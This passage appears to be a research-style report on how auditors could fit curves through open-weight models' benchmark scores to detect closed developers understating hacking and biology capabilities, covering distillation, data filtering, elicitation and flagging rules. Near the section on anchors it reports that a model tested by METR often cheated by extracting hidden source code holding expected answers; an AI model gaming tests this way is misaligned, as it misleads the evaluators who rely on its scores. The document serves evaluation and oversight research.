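Outside evaluators have tested some closed models, which allows a rough look at c. CAISI ran GPT-5 and several open-weight models on Cybench and on CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in web applications. Four of the open-weight models have ECI scores in the May edition: the two versions of DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. A line fitted to those four gives these predictions for GPT-5:

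| Test | Predicted | Measured | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 66% | 65.6% | 0.0 |
| Cybench | 56% | 73.5% | +0.8 |

Four models are too few for a useful prediction interval, and the difference between the two tests may be due to chance. But the results give an auditor no reason to assume that an offset measured on one hacking test applies to another.

Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 are a better pair to compare because they are only 1.3 index points apart in Epoch AI's September data. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and K3 scored 32%, a difference of 0.37 logits. At the invented slope, GPT-5.5's lead on the index accounts for about half of that difference, leaving roughly 0.2 logits. The two scores come from different evaluations, and GLM-5.2 scored 3 points higher in the one that tested K3, so the remainder could be closer to 0.4. Either figure is within the ordinary scatter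 between models.

The strongest closed models are much further from K3's curve. They averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The earlier extrapolation from K3 to Fable 5's level gave 42–58%, which is 0.8 to 1.5 logits lower. If an offset shared by all closed models caused most of that error, GPT-5.5 should be off the curve by a similar amount, but it isn't. It seems more likely that the curve steepens above K3 or that the leading companies train their models heavily in hacking.

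### Training that raises benchmark scores more than skill

Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks, which raises its index value more than its underlying ability. If this adds e points to every open-weight model's index value without improving hacking, the fitted curve shifts e points to the right. At any given index value, the curve is then b·e logits too low, so c = b·e.

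If open-weight models' index scores were inflated by 3 points more than closed models' scores, the prediction would be 0.4 logits too low. The auditor would predict 50% for a closed model whose honest score was 60%, and a developer could hide the difference. Only the excess inflation matters, because index errors shared by open and closed models cancel out.

Ihle's finding that open-weight models trail further on private benchmarks suggests some excess. The earlier upper estimate of nearly 5 index points would produce an offset of about 0.65 logits.

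Kimi K3 also looks stronger on its developer's chosen benchmarks than on exploit development. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, by scaling01's count, but scored about 6 points lower on ExploitBench. Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort, and thezvi thinks the results modestly overstate K3's relative ability. If an index uses maximum-effort scores but the auditor runs the hacking test at a normal setting, the mismatch has the same effect as benchmark tuning.

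Comparisons between single models can mislead, though. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, 83.8% to 78.8%, but trailed it on CVE-Bench, 50.5% to 66.7%, and on Cybench, 40.0% to 46.9%. Benchmark tuning would produce this pattern, but Opus 4 may simply be better at programming than its science results suggest. K2 Thinking also trailed it by 10.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test that developers have every reason to target.

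On a public hacking test, the curve may instead be too high if open-weight developers train for the test itself, because this raises their models' dangerous-capability scores along with their index values. GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5 on CyberGym could partly reflect this, since Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. It appeals to developers with little computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

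The student model can learn only what the teacher's outputs contain. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that collects answers from Claude will get many examples of ordinary programming and very few of exploit development. The student's general capability would then rise more than its hacking skill, which would make c positive and the auditor's prediction too low.

Closed developers don't face the same limit. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes much of the everyday work of improving models as capturing and scaling up synthetic data (training material that models produce). A company can generate this data from its own models with the safeguards off.

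The best-known suspected case of distillation is Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused its developer, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggested distillation might explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits. Nobody appears to have measured how much K3 learned from Claude's outputs, or whether some skills transferred better than others.

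The indirect evidence is mixed. A security tester quoted by thezvi found K3 worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of their benchmarks and was puzzled, because hacking tests mostly measure reasoning about code. Another tester found K3 similar to GPT-5.5 on DeepSec, a private hacking benchmark, roughly as K3's ECI would predict. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that K3 had begun to solve scenarios in CyScenarioBench, as the best closed models had done only a few months earlier.

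The distillation theory may explain only part of K3's low exploit score. The Decoder noted that K3 also lags far behind in mathematics, a subject that Anthropic's safeguards have no reason to block. K3 may therefore be weak at hard problems in general, in addition to missing hacking data.

OpenAI has published one test of whether hacking skill transfers from a stronger model to a weaker one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) collected successful solutions to hacking exercises from an internal precursor to o3 and trained gpt-oss on them. The training didn't improve gpt-oss's scores, even when gpt-oss first reworded the solutions in its own style.

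This experiment involved no safeguards, so blocked requests can't explain the failure. But there were few exercises, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools. The team also didn't test whether other skills would have transferred better from the same amount of data, which an auditor would need to know to estimate c.

### Removing hazardous training data

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights has an extra reason to remove dangerous material from its training data, because users can easily strip out safeguards added later. If this filtering reduces dangerous skills but not general capability, open-weight models will have weaker dangerous skills than closed models with the same index value. A curve fitted to open-weight models will then underestimate closed models' dangerous skills, and it will be harder to notice when a closed developer understates them in a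 report.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs similarly on general benchmarks but was trained on the full amount of this biology data. They trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as its general capability would predict.

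This comparison almost directly measures the class offset in biology, since the two models come from one developer and have nearly the same general capability. The estimated offset is about zero. However, OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o, a closed model, so filtering may not have differed much between its open and closed models. The comparison also tested halving some datasets, not removing all hazardous material.

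Moonshot AI measured a larger effect in hacking. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 that used substantially more computing power in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as Moonshot scaled up this stage. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

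Moonshot then tested the models on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results for all four models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
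|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The fall from 90.5% to 81.0% is 0.8 logits, equivalent to 6 index points at the invented slope. Part of that 0.8 comes from the three-attempt rule. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, or 0.5 logits. An auditor who applied the 0.8-logit figure to a single-attempt test would overcorrect.

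The fall may also reflect very few tasks. All four percentages are consistent with 19, 18, 17 and 7 tasks solved out of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer with the data removed, a difference of less than one standard error, and the true effect could be zero or twice as large.

Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro's data didn't make the model weak at hacking. Its hacking score rose by more than 2 logits over K3's, while its score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%, or about 0.2 logits. The two tests differ in steepness, but K3.1 Pro could still lie above a curve drawn through earlier open-weight models. If so, including it would raise the curve.

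Moonshot's release policy may create an offset in future models too. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the company aims not to publish weights that would advance the overall frontier in cyber capability. It placed K3.1 Pro's hacking skill behind that of closed models that had been public for at least three months. But on the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was only 64 days old when the weights came out. If Moonshot keeps to this policy as general capability rises, its newest models will fall further behind closed models of the same general capability in hacking skill.

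### Unequal elicitation

If an auditor elicits the open-weight models less thoroughly than the developer elicits its closed model, the auditor's curve will be too low. A difference in token budgets alone can cause this, as GPT-5.3-Codex's results showed.

The opposite error is equally possible. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could extract through fine-tuning, but lets evaluators judge a closed model as deployed, with refusals and monitoring in place. This makes sense for deciding whether a release is safe, because nobody can monitor downloaded weights. But an auditor who used the same rule to build a curve would be comparing an open-weight model's maximum capability with a closed model's capability under safeguards, and an honest report on a deployed closed model would look suspiciously low.

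When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they avoided part of this problem by switching off the closed models' system-level safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, so refusals probably don't explain the gap between K3 and the leading models.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, released with the weights on August 5, 2025, is the most detailed published attempt to elicit an open-weight model's full capabilities in dangerous fields. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods.

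For biology, the team trained a version of the model that no longer refused dangerous questions, taught it to search the web better and gave it practice on specialist biology tasks. They ran four internal tests, covering practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in written protocols, long answers about biological threats, and troubleshooting of failed experiments. The nonprofit SecureBio supplied four more. For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 exercises with a terminal and a web browser, and held back a set of professional-level exercises for the final test.

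| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (closed) | One point better on one internal test, worse on the other three; about equal on average on SecureBio's tests | Level or worse on every test |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open-weight) | Slightly better on written protocols; about 3–5 points better on SecureBio's tests | No comparison |
| Kimi K2 (open-weight) | About equal on practical knowledge, better on troubleshooting | No comparison |
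| Qwen3 Thinking (open-weight) | About equal on long answers, better on troubleshooting | No comparison |

On the long-answer biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version passed the human expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and from web search. The model stayed below the expert baseline at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

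Fine-tuning barely improved hacking performance. The score on professional exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Web search rarely produced anything useful. The model's usual failures were managing time poorly, struggling with its tools and stopping too early.

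The team also tried letting the model choose among several next steps, but none of the additional methods raised its score by more than 4 percentage points. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set at least once.

The study acknowledges that it elicited the models' capabilities unequally. It did not fine-tune the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so their scores understate what they can do. If an auditor put all the published biology scores on one plot, gpt-oss would be too high relative to the other open-weight models, and a curve fitted mainly to those models would predict too low a score for a fully elicited closed model. In biology, an auditor would have to fine-tune every open-weight model before comparing it with the study's o3, a version that did not refuse.

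### Whether strong elicitation offsets the bias

Benchmark tuning, distillation and data removal mostly make the open-weight curve too low. Fine-tuning the open-weight models raises the curve and cancels some of the error, which partly defends the four-step check. If the three causes lower open-weight scores by 0.8 logits and fine-tuning restores 0.3, the curve is still 0.5 logits too low. An honest closed model would then score 62% where the auditor predicted 50%, compared with 69% without fine-tuning.

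How much capability fine-tuning restores depends on the field. In biology, it can turn a refusal into a full answer. In hacking, OpenAI's best additional method could have gained 4 points, which is at most 0.16 logits near a score of 50%. That is much less than the 0.5 to 0.8 logits implied by Moonshot's data removal. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that far more training can greatly raise hacking skill, but few auditors could afford training on Moonshot's scale.

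The reply also depends on the developer's elicitation staying weaker than the auditor's. If both fine-tune their models equally well, fine-tuning removes the elicitation error but leaves the other three. If only the auditor fine-tunes, the curve can predict scores that are too high. Suppose fine-tuning adds 1.2 logits to open-weight scores that were 0.8 logits too low, leaving them 0.4 too high. A closed model's developer who tested with prompts alone would then report about 40% where the curve predicted 50%.

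That shortfall may be a false alarm if the developer was reporting how the model behaves with its safeguards on, because 40% could then be accurate. If the developer presented 40% as the most the model can do, the auditor has found a real understatement, though the cause could be weak testing rather than deception.

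## Reducing the error and deciding when a report is anomalous

An auditor can reduce the prediction error by testing a few closed models, waiting for open-weight models to catch up, or choosing a more precise test. Each helps, but not enough to catch moderate under-reporting. In the example with eleven open-weight models, the developer of a model at GPT-5.5's level with a true score of 50% could report 25% and still pass the check.

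### Adding closed models to the calibration set

An anchor model is a closed model that the auditor adds to the calibration set after an outside evaluator has measured it. Suppose an outside evaluator has measured GPT-5.5, which scores 158.22 on the May edition of the ECI, and the auditor wants to check a report on GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.35. The scatter is again 0.4 logits, and the predicted score is 50%.

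| Calibration set | Multiplier on s | t value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven open-weight models | 1.64 | 2.26 | 19–81% |
| With GPT-5.5 added, assuming no class offset | 1.30 | 2.23 | 24–76% |
| With GPT-5.5 added, estimating the class offset | 1.42 | 2.26 | 22–78% |

If the auditor assumes that closed models follow the open-weight curve, the anchor narrows the interval from 63 percentage points to 52. GPT-5.5 is so far from the other models that it more than doubles Sxx, from 117 to 259. The ends of the interval shift by no more than about a percentage point anywhere between 159 and 160 on the index.

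Estimating the class offset is safer. The open-weight models then supply only the slope, and the auditor extends the line 1.1 points from GPT-5.5 instead of 7.8 points from Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5's own scatter carries over fully into the prediction, which widens the interval a little. But the prediction no longer assumes that open-weight and closed models share a curve, and a bend in the curve between K2.6 and GPT-5.5 matters much less.

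One distant anchor gives only a rough estimate of the offset. With GPT-5.5 alone, the 95% margin is ±1.4 logits. Using four closed models inside the calibration range instead (o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5) reduces the margin to ±0.55 logits. The auditor would then probably notice an offset of 1 logit but could easily miss one of 0.5. An offset measured on models from 2025 may also be out of date, because developers keep changing how they train for hacking.

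An error in an anchor distorts the prediction more than an error in an ordinary calibration point. If the outside evaluator's score for GPT-5.5 is 1 logit too low, the prediction for GPT-5.5 Pro falls from 50% to 35% if the auditor assumes no offset, and by the full logit, to 27%, if the auditor estimates the offset. A developer that gave evaluators a weakened version of one model could therefore hide an understated score for the next. Using anchors from several developers would make this harder.

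Sometimes the evaluator can't settle on a score. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated length of task it could complete with 50% reliability was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust, so an auditor would do better to leave such a model out.

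### What outside evaluators may measure and publish

CAISI has published usable anchors, such as its hacking scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI switched off these models' system-level safeguards but not the refusals that developers train into the models. If one of these models refused some tasks, its anchor score would be too low, and so would the auditor's prediction for the next closed model.

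This supply of anchors depends on developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the two institutes as voluntary. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with the developer, and those of DeepSeek and Qwen models as done without company involvement. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the assessment. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

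In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported the terms in detail. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the conditions.

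| Evaluator and developer | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not to model architecture or customer data | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
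| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to subvert human control | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

These arrangements may produce few anchors. The OpenAI assessments mainly concern alignment and monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so they will probably not produce hacking or biology scores. SecureBio's work at Anthropic is closer to what an auditor needs, but it has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and the weakest publication rights. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding both after the current review.

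METR has the strongest terms, but even those may not lead to a published score. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely shared their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. An auditor needs scores to fit a curve, so an anchor requires the developer to allow publication of the score, the model's name and the test settings.

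Anchors for unreleased models would be the most useful, because those models are furthest beyond the calibration range. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers supplied their most capable internal models but decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

Testing also poses security risks. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers during cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models, and that AISI stopped the related tests. Evaluators need secure facilities to safely test the models that would make the best anchors.

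### Rechecking old reports

An auditor who can't get an anchor can wait until open-weight models reach the closed model's level, then test them and recheck the developer's old report by interpolation. This delays the check by the forward lag, which has been seven to nine months on the ECI.

Suppose three new open-weight models appear at 156, 158 and 160. Adding them to the original eleven narrows the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 from 20–80% to 27–73%. More importantly, the auditor can see whether the curve bends above K2.6 instead of guessing its shape there.

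A late recheck is probably most useful as a deterrent, because a developer that publishes a low score today would know that anyone could test the claim within a year. Rechecks could also reveal a habit of underreporting if several of one developer's old scores turn out to be too low.

Waiting to recheck a report introduces other errors. A public test may leak into the training data of newer open-weight models, which would raise their scores and make an honest old report look too low. Hacking tools also improve, so the auditor should rerun the test with tools from the time of the report. OpenAI notes that the "harness", the software through which a model uses tools and tracks information, can change measured performance. The recheck would be fair only if developers published their harness, token budget and scoring rule.

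The first open-weight model to reach the required level may also be a poor guide, especially if its developer removed hacking data from its training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. An auditor should wait for a second or third model at that level from other developers, but waiting doesn't remove the class offset.

### Better tests and several curves

A more precise test can help as much as an anchor. On a 40-task test, chance accounts for more than 60% of the assumed variance around the curve. Removing all that noise would reduce s from 0.4 to about 0.24 logits and narrow the interval for GPT-5.5 from 20–80% to about 30–70%.

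The actual gain may be smaller, because models differ even on precise tests. The three closed models in CAISI's report scattered by about 0.35 logits across its two hacking tests, despite small standard errors.

The auditor should also prefer tests that award partial credit and include tasks hard enough that the strongest closed models score well below the maximum. Harder tests cost more to build and run, and the auditor can use only those for which the developer also reports results.

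No test can show how the curve behaves beyond the last calibration model, so the auditor should fit several shapes and publish the prediction from each. The next table shows the effect of changing the slope above K2.6, starting from a line that has a slope of 0.134 logits per point and predicts 50% for GPT-5.5. The rule in the next subsection would flag a reported score below the value in the last column.

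| Slope above K2.6 | Expected score for GPT-5.5 | Flag a report below |
|---|---|---|
| Half as steep | 39% | 17% |
| Unchanged | 50% | 24% |
| Twice as steep | 71% | 44% |

All three curves fit the eleven open-weight models equally well, so a cautious auditor would flag only a report below 17%, which is low under all three. This avoids accusing an honest developer because the curve bends, but more under-reporting goes undetected. A report of 30% would be suspicious only if the curve steepens, which is a reason to publish the whole table.

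### The flagging rule

An auditor looking for concealed capability cares only about reports that are too low, so a one-sided 5% test is appropriate. If the statistical model behind the test is correct, it flags one honest report in twenty. With eleven open-weight models, the auditor flags any report more than 1.83 standard errors below the prediction on the logit scale.

For a predicted score of 50%, the standard error is 0.42 logits at the centre of the calibration range and 0.62 at GPT-5.5:

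- At the centre, 1.83 × 0.42 is 0.77 logits, so the auditor flags reports below about 32%.
- At GPT-5.5, 1.83 × 0.62 is 1.14 logits, so the auditor flags reports below about 24%.

If the honest score equals the prediction, a developer can therefore hide up to 18 percentage points at the centre and 26 at GPT-5.5. A developer can hide more if its model is unusually good at hacking. For example, if GPT-5.5's honest score were 65%, its developer could report 25%, hiding 40 points, and still pass.

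Honest scores scatter around the curve, so the chance of catching a given understatement rises gradually:

| Developer lowers an honest 50% to | Chance of a flag at the centre | Chance of a flag at GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 39% | 23% |
| 24% | 82% | 52% |
| 16% | 98% | 79% |

These detection chances average over the scatter in honest scores, so a cut to 24% at GPT-5.5 would be detected only about half the time.

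An anchor improves the rule modestly. For GPT-5.5 Pro, adding GPT-5.5 as an anchor raises the flagging threshold from 23% to 28% if the auditor assumes no class offset, or to 26% if the auditor estimates the offset. Even a perfectly known curve would raise the threshold only to 34%, because the closed model's own scatter would remain.

The 5% false-alarm rate also depends on the class offset. If closed models' true scores are 0.5 logits below the open-weight curve, the rule flags about 18% of honest reports at GPT-5.5's level. If they are 0.5 logits above it, false alarms become rare, but a developer can understate a model's score by correspondingly more without being flagged.

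### Checking many models and several tests

An auditor who checks enough reports will eventually flag an honest one. With four developers and five tests each, the auditor makes 20 checks. If all the reports are honest, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

The errors won't be fully independent, because all the checks on one test use the same fitted line. If that line is too high, the auditor may flag several honest developers at once, which could look like industry-wide deception. An auditor who flags several developers on the same test therefore has reason to check the line before suspecting deception.

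The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of checks. For 20 checks, each gets a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, and the multiplier rises from 1.83 to 3.69. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% even when the errors are related, but it makes the check much weaker:

| Position on the index | Flag below, one check | Flag below, 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the range | 32% | 18% |
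| GPT-5.5 | 24% | 9% |

At GPT-5.5's level, a developer could then report 10% for a model that actually scored 50%. CAISI faces a related problem with its trend lines, so it draws a wider band that covers the entire line with 95% confidence. With eleven models, that means multiplying the standard error by 2.92 instead of 2.26. But the band covers only the error in the line, so an auditor judging individual models would still have to add their scatter around it.

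An auditor can reduce the error by averaging several tests of one model instead of looking for the worst result. Suppose a developer reports four hacking scores, each with a prediction of 50%. If the errors were independent, averaging the shortfalls in logits would halve the standard error, and the auditor could flag reports that average below about 37%. If half the variance is common to all four tests, because some models are better at hacking overall, the threshold drops to about 30%.

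Averaging works best against a developer that understates all four scores. A developer that understates one alarming result and reports the other three honestly would lower the average by only a quarter of the understatement. Testing the lowest of the four scores would catch that developer more often, but without a correction it would raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 19%. The auditor should choose between the two methods before seeing the reports.

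### What to do after a flag

Most flags could be false even when the rule works as designed. Suppose an auditor checks 400 reports at GPT-5.5's level, and developers have understated 20 of them by enough that the rule has an even chance of catching each one. The rule flags about 10 of those 20 and about 19 of the 380 honest reports, so about a third of the flags are correct. If understatement is rarer than one report in twenty, a smaller share of the flags is correct.

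A flag justifies a retest because direct measurement is far more precise than the prediction. CAISI's standard error of about 3 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond gives a 95% margin of about 6 points, while the prediction for GPT-5.5 is 50%, plus or minus 30 points. A retest would easily distinguish a model that scores 24% from one that scores 50%. The curve is therefore most useful for choosing which reports outside evaluators should check in their limited time with closed models.

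Before asking for a retest, the auditor should check the token budget, the scoring rule, the safeguards and the edition of the index, since a mismatch in any of them could cause the shortfall. The evaluator should then run the model twice, once with the developer's published settings and once with the strongest elicitation available. If the first run reproduces the reported score and the second scores much higher, the developer reported its own test accurately but elicited the model weakly. If the first run scores much higher than the developer reported, the published score is wrong for those settings, though the developer may have made a mistake or tested an earlier version.

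To establish concealment, investigators would need evidence of what the company knew, such as an earlier internal run with a higher score, and outside evaluators may struggle to get it. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, none of OpenAI's embedded assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

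A developer can also refuse a retest. Refusal doesn't prove concealment either, since companies have other reasons to limit access, such as protecting trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that trade secrets dominated companies' negotiations with evaluators. The auditor can still publish the flag, the range of predictions and the refusal, and repeat the check when open-weight models reach the closed model's level.
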